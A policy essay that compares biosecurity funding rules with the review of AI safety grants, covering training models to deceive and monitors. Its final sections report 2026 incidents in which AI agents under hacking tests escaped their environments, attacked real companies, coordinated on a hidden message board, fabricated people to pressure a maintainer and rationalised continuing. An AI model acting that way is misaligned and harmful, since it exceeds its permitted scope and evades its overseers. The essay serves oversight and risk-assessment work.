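# Limits of biosecurity funding precedents for judging AI safety grants

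## How funders review dangerous biology

AI safety grants fund research, testing, training or policy work that aims to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. They go to university groups, non-profits, individual researchers and occasionally companies. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, divided about $7 million among 37 research projects, most of it from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, a Californian grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2017 it gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, which later released ChatGPT.

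People who share the aims of the OpenAI grant still disagree about whether it made anyone safer. A project meant to reduce a danger can add to it, and the funder has to judge this risk before paying. Funders of the life sciences faced this problem earlier. A virologist who wants to know whether a bird flu could start spreading among people can try to make a strain that does, but success would create a new danger. These funders have spent more than a decade writing down which projects of this kind to refuse, which to fund under conditions and which to stop. An AI grantmaker looking for a model can find a procedure there, with screening questions, committees and deadlines. The two fields also share some of their funding. Coefficient Giving supported the work behind the biosecurity guidance described below.

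Dual-use research is done for a benefit, but its results could also do harm. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* applies the term to any genetic mutation that has this effect. Most such work is harmless, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin. The dispute is about work that makes pathogens more dangerous. An information hazard is a risk that comes from true information spreading to people who could do harm with it. The recipe for a dangerous virus poses this risk even if it is never shared.

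In the debate about AI, capabilities spillover is the part of a safety project's results that makes AI systems more capable or more profitable. For example, a technique that gets a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer to use and also easier to sell. Acceleration is how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of some action, measured in days, weeks or months. The biology rules have no counterpart to acceleration because they cover only what an experiment might release or reveal, not whether it makes a whole technology arrive sooner.

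### How the US rules developed

Gain-of-function research became a political issue in 2011, after two laboratories adapted H5N1 bird flu to pass between ferrets through the air. In 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the studies they funded on 15 high-consequence pathogens and toxins, including bird flu and anthrax, according to the trade news site ClearanceJobs (2012). A 2014 policy required universities and other research institutions to oversee such research too. That October the White House also paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing work on enhanced pandemic pathogens case by case. In May 2024 a new policy merged the 2012 and 2014 dual-use rules with the 2017 framework, according to a notice from the National Institutes of Health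 (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research. The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which called for an end to federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days after the order. In June NIH set out how it would terminate or suspend funding for existing projects. The replacement policy took more than fourteen months. In the meantime it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted.

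### The two documents

That replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It binds researchers who seek or hold federal funding for life sciences research, their institutions and the agencies that fund them. Privately funded work is mostly not covered. The policy sorts research as follows.

| Kind of research | Federal funding |
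|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed only after an independent body has reviewed it, to make sure it is not in fact dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
| Other research abroad that could pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the agency has assessed the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |
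| Other life sciences research | Allowed, once the researcher and the institution have attested that they checked it against the definitions |

Everything turns on the definition of "dangerous", which has two parts. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and it must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

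- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or helping it to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

"Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research is work that "could potentially" produce the same outcomes with the same consequences. Research is therefore prohibited if the risk is substantial and reviewable if the outcomes are only possible. The policy narrows the second category slightly, to outcomes that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", but gives no figure for either threshold. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as a single clear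 standard that replaces several "complex and subjective" ones. The policy does set a single standard, but it's hard to see how that standard is less subjective when so much depends on the words "substantial" and "non-trivial".

The other document has no legal force. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* came out of the International Bio Funders' Compact, a group of research funders who have committed themselves to safety and security in the work they pay for. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, led the drafting, with outside advisers who included an epidemiologist, an ethicist and the biosecurity director of a vaccine funder. Its publication does not commit every signatory of the Compact. It has three steps: a rapid screening, a detailed assessment of the proposals that the screening catches, and measures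 to reduce the risks that the assessment finds. Research that could cause widespread harm to people should go ahead, under this guidance, only if funder and researcher can meet four core requirements:

- they can demonstrate that the work will be safe, secure and responsible
- they have taken measures to minimise the risk that remains
- they can give adequate assurance of substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan for sharing those benefits fairly around the world
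- they can demonstrate that no safer research would reach the same public health ends

This puts a heavy burden of proof on the people who want the project. Basic research with no foreseeable application would struggle to meet the requirement of near-term benefit, however good the science.

### The order of a review

The two documents follow roughly the same sequence: a trigger, an estimate of harm, a search for a safer alternative, a weighing of benefit against risk, conditions, and follow-up. They differ in who carries out each step and in how much judgement they allow.

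The trigger is the test that decides whether a proposal gets a special risk review. Under NTI's guidance, the funder applies it only to shortlisted proposals that have passed scientific review, to avoid assessing the risks of projects that wouldn't be funded anyway. The funder sets aside purely computational work because the guidance for it is still in preparation. In other proposals, the funder looks for a pathogen with known epidemic or pandemic potential, a modification that could make an agent capable of large-scale harm, or an agent whose capacity to spread and do damage is unknown. If a proposal involves any of these, it goes to detailed assessment. Otherwise, it gets only the ordinary safety and ethics checks.

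In the U.S. government's review process, the principal investigator compares the project with the policy's definitions before applying and attests to the result in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the agency then looks for dangerous work that both of them missed. The 2012 policy started from a list of agents, so researchers could quickly tell whether it applied. Now a project involving any microorganism or toxin capable of causing harm can fall within scope, depending on what the experiment might do to it. This catches dangerous work on organisms that nobody thought to list, but it requires every applicant to predict what their experiment might do.

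The funder next estimates harm, and NTI separates how bad it could be from how likely it is. To judge magnitude, the funder asks whether the pathogen could spread well beyond its present reach, whether the research might make it more transmissible, more severe or harder to treat, and whether someone malicious could misuse the resulting knowledge. The questions about probability are more practical. The funder asks whether the procedures will create infectious aerosols and whether the laboratory will handle large volumes, infected animals or untested methods. The funder also considers the laboratory's biosafety classification, what that classification means in the country concerned, the safety staff's experience and the institution's record. A "yes" to a question about magnitude generally points to greater potential harm. But the guidance has no scoring system and no threshold at which a funder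 must refuse, so two careful funders could work through the same questions and reach different conclusions.

Before applying for U.S. federal money, a researcher writes an initial risk-benefit analysis with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the agency is seriously considering the project, the researcher and the committee then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The U.S. government policy covers a broad range of harms, such as a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system or losses of trade in an important commodity. Under the policy, the negative effects could also include an information hazard.

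The search for a safer alternative is the part of NTI's guidance that funders in other fields could most easily adopt unchanged. The funder first asks whether a less dangerous method would yield the same or similar knowledge. Instead of making a virus more transmissible, for example, a laboratory could disable the genes it suspects and see what the virus can no longer do, or compare existing strains on a computer. The funder then asks whether a similar sum could produce the same public health benefit by another route, even if the scientific findings were quite different. The guidance's example is vaccine development. Showing that no other experiment would answer the research question is therefore not enough to justify the proposal, because the money might do as much good if spent on something else.

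The US policy, as written, has no separate step of this kind and instead requires changes to the experiment. The risk mitigation plan must include whatever modifications will ensure that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, and the policy states that the plan cannot be used to permit such research. A laboratory therefore cannot make a prohibited project acceptable by doing the same dangerous work under stronger containment.

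NTI then leaves it to the funder to decide whether the expected benefits are important and likely enough to outweigh the risks, compared with safer uses of the same funds. The funder should also consider whether the people who would benefit are the same people who would bear the risk, and may consult those affected, such as residents near a field site.

The U.S. government has decided in advance that some life sciences research should not happen anywhere, because its potential benefits do not outweigh its potential risks. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement by the agency's director, calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Infectious disease specialists have objected that limits on carefully regulated experiments could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak,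 according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Reviewers still have some discretion, because a footnote to the definition of prohibited research requires them to weigh a contribution to vaccines and other medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

The independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole federal government, reviews work in the "potential" category. Its members are to cover fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics, and the government has to disclose their names. The body sends a recommendation to the funding agency, which makes the decision on the grant. The U.S. government's target for the body is 90 days from receipt of the papers, "to the extent practicable", but emergencies and matters critical to national security can get an expedited 30-day review.

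The case for an external review panel rests partly on experience with panels inside the funding agency. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that in 2016 an ad hoc committee of NIH scientists let through a proposal for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology on assumptions they had not checked. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group with a position to argue, and one case is weak evidence of how the committee usually worked. Still, an agency that has already found a project scientifically attractive is poorly placed to judge its dangers.

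Funders attach conditions to projects that pass the earlier stages of review. Under NTI's guidance, the funder confirms that the laboratory meets international biosafety standards, that a qualified biosafety officer has approved the work, and that the grantee has plans for biosecurity, for handling sensitive findings before publication, and for pausing if something unexpected turns up. If an institution falls short, the funder can decline the project or pay for the missing safety staff and equipment. For federal grants, the approved mitigation plan becomes part of the terms of the award, which include duties to stop work and penalties for noncompliance.

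The documents differ most on follow-up. NTI wrote its guidance for the period before funding and asks only that funders take "reasonable steps" to see that grantees comply with the law and relevant policies. Under the U.S. government's more extensive system, the institution's committee checks each reviewed project against its mitigation plan at least once a year, agencies report annually to the White House, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which researchers declared their work harmless. The audits matter because researchers assess for themselves whether their work needs review, and a wrong "no" would otherwise go unnoticed. Neither document gives figures on how often such reviews catch a dangerous project or block a useful one, so the case for the sequence rests more on its logic than on measured results.

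### What is in place

Much of the American review system may not exist yet. Counting from 20 July 2026, the independent review body was due within 90 days (by 18 October) and the agencies' guidance to research institutions within 120 days (by 17 November). Institutions have 180 days (until 16 January 2027) to set up their own committees, and each agency has the same period to issue guidance fitting the policy to its own mission. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, all work identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research stays paused until both the guidance and the review body exist.

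It is uncertain whether the body and the guidance are in place. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a web page updated after 19 August, still described the research as paused, but neither date had arrived by then. A summary of the policy by the law firm Jones Day (2026), published on 17 November, mentions neither the body nor the guidance, but it is only one paragraph long, so the omission is weak evidence that they are not in place. Until both are, potentially dangerous work that depends on federal money has to wait and does not get the 90-day review.

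## Deciding which grants need a risk review

An AI safety grant would almost never trigger a risk review under the criteria biology funders use, because those criteria start with something physical, such as a pathogen, a toxin or a modified organism. Most AI safety projects consist of researchers, software and rented computers, so a funder who applied a biosecurity screen unchanged could go years without reviewing a grant.

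### Triggers that begin with an agent

The U.S. government defines a biological agent as a microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can cause disease or other harm to living things, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers use it to design novel agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the designed agent. The one exception is computational work that involves an "entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person on a government list. Because that exception depends on who does the work, a listed institution abroad cannot receive federal money even for a harmless biological model, while an American university remains eligible for money to design a dangerous virus on a computer.

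The White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes it as an oversight body that will review how researchers use the technology. Under the policy itself, however, the group only monitors these developments and has no say over any grant.

Under NTI's guidance, funders use other guidelines for research done entirely on computers, with no laboratory component, until NTI finishes its own. The guidance also excludes AI-enabled design that could lead to engineered organisms, for which NTI promises a separate framework. Funders who sign NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), the pledge behind the guidance, do agree to review computational proposals with potentially harmful applications, but at the point where a digital design becomes physical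 material. NIH (2026) drew a similar boundary in August in a draft biosafety policy, which would cover biomedical research with biohazards "in laboratory settings".

The exemption for computational work is reasonable in biology, because a virus that exists only as a design can't infect anybody. Building it takes a laboratory, materials and often an order of synthetic DNA. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls the companies that fill those orders the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening of the orders mandatory, according to Nextgov. The exemption therefore postpones scrutiny to a later, physical step.

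Software has no such step, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can use a trained model or a better training method as soon as it exists. An AI funder who exempts computational work from risk review has therefore given up the review altogether.

UKRI, the UK's national research funder, has a broader policy than the US. Its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated on 2 June 2026, covers AI and molecular modelling in research on pathogens or toxins, models of how airborne pathogens spread, and AI systems that design experiments without human intervention. It also includes unrestricted access to computational tools that may enable risky research. This example is closest to the problem with AI safety grants, because the harm comes from other people having the tool and the applicant may never enter a laboratory. But the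 statement covers tools only where they intersect with the biological and biomedical sciences, so it would not cover a project on how language models deceive their users.

Other biology funders are moving in the same direction. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, now sets expectations for its grantees in nine areas, including the responsible development of emerging technologies (Shallcross and Hebbeler, *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*).

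### The drug-design model

A case from 2022 shows what an agent-based trigger can miss. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, describe how Urbina and colleagues altered an AI model for drug discovery. The model normally proposed molecules to act on a disease and was penalized for toxicity. The researchers rewarded toxicity instead, and the model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it rated as extremely poisonous.

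The 2026 US policy would not cover such a project, both because the work was computational and because a synthetic poison is generally not a biological agent. A funder following NTI's guidance would have had to look for other guidelines. The UKRI statement covers research that may inform the design of toxins, so it would probably have applied to the altered version.

It's less clear that any of them would have caught the original model. An application to build it would have accurately described a medical tool that steers away from poisons. The danger was that someone could misuse the finished tool after a small change, and a reviewer could find that only by asking what other people could do with it. The same question applies to much AI safety work. For example, a dataset that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests could teach it to comply if someone swapped the labels.

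### From lists to outcomes

A funder of AI safety research has no physical agent to look for, but it could list risky topics or describe risky results. American biosecurity policy has tried both, starting with a list in 2012 and moving to a description of risky results in 2026. The 2024 policy replaced a short list with broad categories (Zimmer and Mueller, *New York Times*, 2024), but it was narrower than a proposal from the year before (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024).

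Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the 2026 policy's provision for grey areas because no set of lists could cover everything life scientists might come up with. The drawback is that institutions must check even ongoing work that nobody thought risky, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). DNA suppliers face a similar change on 13 October 2026, when they must start catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. On 2 October, Ram reported that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised them.

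For AI, a list would have to name methods or subjects, such as reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results), cyber-attacks or models above a certain size. It would go out of date faster than a list of pathogens, because AI methods change within a year or two, while anthrax is much the same organism it was in 2012. Many AI methods also serve both safety and capabilities research, so a list that included reinforcement learning would send both a study of why models cheat on their tests and a plan to train a stronger model to review.

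Outcomes transfer better. A funder could restate the seven in the US policy roughly like this:

| Outcome in the US policy | Nearest equivalent in an AI project |
|---|---|
| Making the agent more harmful | Giving a model a damaging skill, such as breaking into computers |
| Weakening immunity or a vaccine | Finding a way around the safeguards on models already in use |
| Making the agent resist treatment or evade detection | Training a model to hide its behaviour from monitors, or to keep that behaviour through later safety training |
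| Making it more stable or helping it to spread | Making a dangerous model much cheaper to run or easier to copy |
| Changing which hosts or tissues it infects | Extending an attack on one model so that it works on many |
| Making a host population more susceptible | Working out how AI systems can best manipulate people |
| Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent | Restoring a dangerous skill that a developer had removed from a model |

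Safety researchers do several of these things on purpose. They train a model to hide what it is doing to test whether a monitor detects it, and they attack safeguards so developers can fix them. An AI funder who copied the US prohibition would rule out some of the most useful tests in the field. It would be better for the funder to treat a match with the table as a reason to look more closely at the grant.

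None of the seven outcomes in the table resembles making AI systems in general more capable, cheaper or more profitable. A funder who cares about capabilities spillover has to add that outcome, with no wording from biology to borrow.

The US policy's threshold is also worth borrowing. An experiment meets it if people with the relevant expertise would generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't need to be confident that the outcome will happen, but the experiment is excluded if they would think it technically possible but highly unlikely. Applied to AI, a project needs a review if researchers who know the method would expect, with non-trivial likelihood, that it will produce an outcome in the table. For most rows, this should work about as well as it does in biology. For example, a computer security specialist can judge whether a project is likely to yield a working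 attack.

The test is not useful for spillover. Making a pathogen more transmissible is an unusual result, so asking how likely it is singles out a few experiments. But almost any safety project that improves a real system is likely to contribute something to AI capabilities, however little, so a likelihood test would flag them all. The threshold also has to cover the size of the contribution. A funder could ask whether experts would expect, with non-trivial likelihood, that a company building leading models would adopt the result for its performance or cost, even if the company had no interest in safety. That is still a judgement, and the word "generally" in the American test relies on experts mostly agreeing, when they often disagree about how much a line of safety research helps capabilities.

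### The National Science Foundation's exclusion rule

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has used a simpler filter. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, NSF offered $20 million over two years for research on making machine-learning systems safe. It expected to make about nine awards a year, of up to $1.5 million each. It ruled out proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. For example, a proposal to make a medical image classifier more accurate, on the grounds that a more accurate classifier is safer, would have been ineligible.

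This is a rule about scope, so a proposal that fails it gets no money and no risk review. NSF doesn't present it as a protection against danger. In the same passage, the agency also excludes research on securing systems against adversaries, which few people would call a hazard. Still, a grantmaker could use the rule as a trigger by sending the proposals it excludes to review. This would take little effort, because a programme officer only has to read how the applicant expects the safety benefit to come about.

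People have disagreed about how much the rule excludes. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement on the online forum LessWrong, says it explicitly excludes research with high "capabilities externalities" (another name for capabilities spillover). A commenter there read the wording more narrowly, as excluding only work that makes a system safer by improving its performance on standard measures. Under that reading, the rule might still admit a project that improves a model's situational awareness (its grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in), or tools for understanding models that turn out to be more useful for building them than for making them safe.

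The commenter's argument is stronger. NSF's test concerns how a project improves safety, and a project can improve safety directly while also producing a large commercial by-product. For example, NSF later gave Princeton University an award for technology that monitors self-driving cars and home robots and intervenes when necessary. The purpose is plainly safety, and the rule gives no reason to exclude it. If the technology is reliable, it could also help a company start selling its robots sooner. The rule would not have prompted anyone to ask whether that would be bad.

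### Too narrow and too broad

NSF's rule would catch very few grants if used as a trigger for risk review. Few applicants for safety funding propose to raise accuracy and call the result safety, and those who do can rewrite the proposal around a safety measure. A trigger that requires a biological agent would catch even fewer. It might catch a laboratory study of whether chatbots help novices do biology, such as Active Site's in 2025 (listed in a Homeland Security News Wire digest), but only if the study used dangerous organisms. A trigger like this does harm by giving false reassurance, because the funder can report that every grant passed.

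The opposite mistake is to review any project that could advance AI capabilities. Research into how models reach their answers could do so, as could better tests of what models can do and better methods of correcting them. That covers most safety research that involves experiments on models, leaving mainly policy work and some theory. Even a training fellowship might need review, since some of its fellows will take jobs at AI companies. A small foundation that sent all of these to detailed review would either delay its whole programme or start approving the reviews without reading them.

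Biology has this problem too. When the White House issued its order on gain-of-function research in May 2025, several experts called the wording vague and so broad that it could curtail studies with little risk and high potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The policy that followed drew similar complaints. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls and who contributed to NTI's guidance, thinks agencies could implement it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Given this uncertainty, an AI funder shouldn't expect to get the wording right at the first attempt.

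Two habits from biology make a broad trigger easier to live with. NTI has funders screen only shortlisted proposals, which keeps the numbers down. UKRI tells applicants that declaring a misuse risk will not prejudice the funding decision, so they have less reason to hide one. An AI funder could adopt both, and put a few short questions to each shortlisted applicant:

- Will the project create, modify or design a biological agent or a toxic chemical?
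- Will it run AI systems that could act on computers or people outside the test?
- Would a company building leading models want the results even if it had no interest in safety?
- Could someone misuse what the project releases after only a small change to it?

A "yes" would send only that part of the project to review. Under the first question, biological work falls under existing biosecurity rules, and the computational designs those rules leave out are also covered. The second question is included because AI systems under test have broken into real organisations' computers. The third will cause the most argument because applicants tend to overestimate how useful their work is and underestimate its side effects, so the funder should answer it separately from the applicant and compare the two answers.

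A funder can test the questions on its own grants from last year before using them on new applicants. If they flag nearly all of those grants, or none, the questions need rewording.

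## Checking whether the project itself could cause an accident

The most obvious danger in a virology laboratory is an accident, such as a researcher breathing in the virus under study or carrying it home. This is a direct hazard, meaning harm that the funded work can itself cause while it is under way. Most AI safety grants carry no direct hazard, and a funder could once have skipped checking for one. In 2026, however, AI systems under test broke into the computers of real companies, so grants that fund such tests now need the kind of check that a laboratory gets.

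### What the funded work handles

Theory and policy projects involve documents and mathematics. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model reaches its answers, work with the model itself, but mostly by giving it text and recording what happens inside it. If the model can't run commands or send messages, the worst likely outcome during the project is a year of work with no useful results.

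The hazard begins when a model can act, as an AI agent can. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Donors pay for tests of agents. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants, worth more than $5 million in total, from a fund that leading AI companies set up with philanthropic partners such as the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. One grant pays the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of agents that use computers. Another pays SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to assess whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The hazard of either project depends on whether its agents can reach real systems, which a reviewer couldn't tell from its title.

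Laboratory trials that test whether AI helps novices do biology also need a closer look, as do experiments that train a model to misbehave.

### Laboratory trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Active Site trial, the largest public trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together imitate the procedure for building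 a virus from its genetic sequence.

Only four people with AI help (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing human cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and because the models are now more than a year old.

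For a funder worried about accidents, the trial's precautions matter more than its result. Participants made adeno-associated virus particles carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. The virus is not known to cause disease, so the trial would have passed a screen for dangerous organisms, but it had other protections. An ethics board approved the protocol, and participants had to complete safety training. An advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board, so it was not fully independent of the trial's funders.

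Most of these precautions are ordinary practice in biology, and a funder can use the NTI guidance to ask for them. The trial also had a side effect that the guidance doesn't mention. It taught about 95 of the 153 participants to keep human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth. This routine skill is no cause for alarm, but a harder trial would teach harder skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had a researcher on the project. METR (2026) puts the project's cost at $1.9 million and argues for trials that test whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, though it acknowledges that these would need more oversight. A funder should review such a trial as a biology grant, whichever programme pays for it.

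### Models trained to misbehave

Some researchers train a model to lie, cheat or hide its aims so that they can test monitors on it. They argue, much as virologists who enhance a virus do, that people should encounter the danger in a laboratory before they encounter it outside. Critics of the AI experiments have noticed the similarity. They don't claim that it settles the matter, but they expect similar failures and think researchers are too optimistic about their own plans.

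*Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a forum post, uses "gain-of-function" to describe research that gives AI systems abilities no sane person would want them to have. Its author wonders whether researchers should restrict such experiments to very simple systems and keep the code off public websites, where it could end up in the training data of later models. A commenter replied that all technological development is gain-of-function research on matter, and that the question is how dangerous the gained function is.

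Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, has defended most of this work on similar grounds. In his standard example, researchers train a weak model under a weak overseer and watch whether the model tries to overpower the overseer when it has the chance. If it does, they learn something about how stronger models might behave and can use the model to test remedies. The risk of escape isn't worth worrying about, because the model couldn't do much if it got out. Christiano thinks such a demonstration would also persuade many machine-learning researchers who doubt that the problem is real.

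He makes an exception for work that probes dangerous capabilities, such as training a model on hacking-like tasks to see how close it is to being capable of serious damage. He accepts that this work carries real risk and must pass a cost-benefit analysis, just as gain-of-function research on viruses must. He also thinks outside oversight is reasonable, because people grow attached to their own projects and the researchers who choose risky work tend to be those who worry least about it.

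Christiano's distinction is useful for grantmakers. Enhancing a virus gives it an ability it lacked, while training a model to deceive mostly changes how it uses the abilities it already has, so a small model trained to lie is still limited in what it can do. The analogy with virology is strong when the model is already capable, or when the training makes it better at something harmful.

Critics answer that if the controls on a capable model deliberately trained to be misaligned failed and it spread, it could do far more damage than an ordinary model that is probably well behaved. Defenders reply that rejecting the research on this ground requires believing both that models would rarely turn out misaligned unless somebody made them so and that a small amount of misaligned AI in a laboratory could cause a global catastrophe. Few people in AI safety hold the first belief, but a funder who does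 has a consistent reason to refuse. Researchers can often avoid the dispute by training a harmless substitute. For example, they can test whether reviewers notice sabotage by training a model to insert a bug that deletes one particular file.

A recent experiment falls outside Christiano's standard example because the model was not weak. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a large Opus-class model on 80 sets of tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In later tests, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of this reached the outside world, because a second language model was simulating all the computer systems involved. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

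The simulation kept the tests safe, and a funder could require a grantee to use one too. But it covered only testing, and a model that learns by acting on a computer can also cause trouble during training, which is when OpenAI's difficulties began in 2026.

### The testing accidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or companies during tests of how well models could hack. In these tests, an agent has to break into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of text. The testers had switched off or reduced the safeguards used in the public versions so that they could measure the models' full abilities. The organisations' accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and *Incident Report* from the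 UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access during the test | Blocked, but the agents got out | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| When it happened | July, after earlier signs in May and June | 25 to 28 July | January, and again from April |
| How the organisation found out | A security alert on 19 July | A security alert on 28 July | A review of old records that began on 23 July |
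| Public disclosure | 21 July | 4 August | 30 July |

OpenAI's accident was the largest. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack. The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, taken full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

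*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents behaved. The investigators came from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In a post of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, although each was working in a separate environment.

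OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security staff repaired it and testing resumed, but the people in charge of the response didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI now estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion if it had been running on these tests.

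Afterwards, OpenAI restricted access to the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity.

The British accident was smaller. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused to accept it. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert on 28 July. It has found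 no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that several cases came close and that preventing harm in them depended on somebody being vigilant.

After reading OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for accidents and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. A contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. The environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, although the models had been told they were not. In one case a model copied credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs, and notified the contractor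 and the victims four days later. Neither of the two victims it could reach at that point had noticed anything.

A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth accident, from January, which the first search had missed. It also withdrew part of the company's July explanation, which had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models because the models had said they were in a simulation. Anthropic now concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. When Anthropic re-ran parts of that case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

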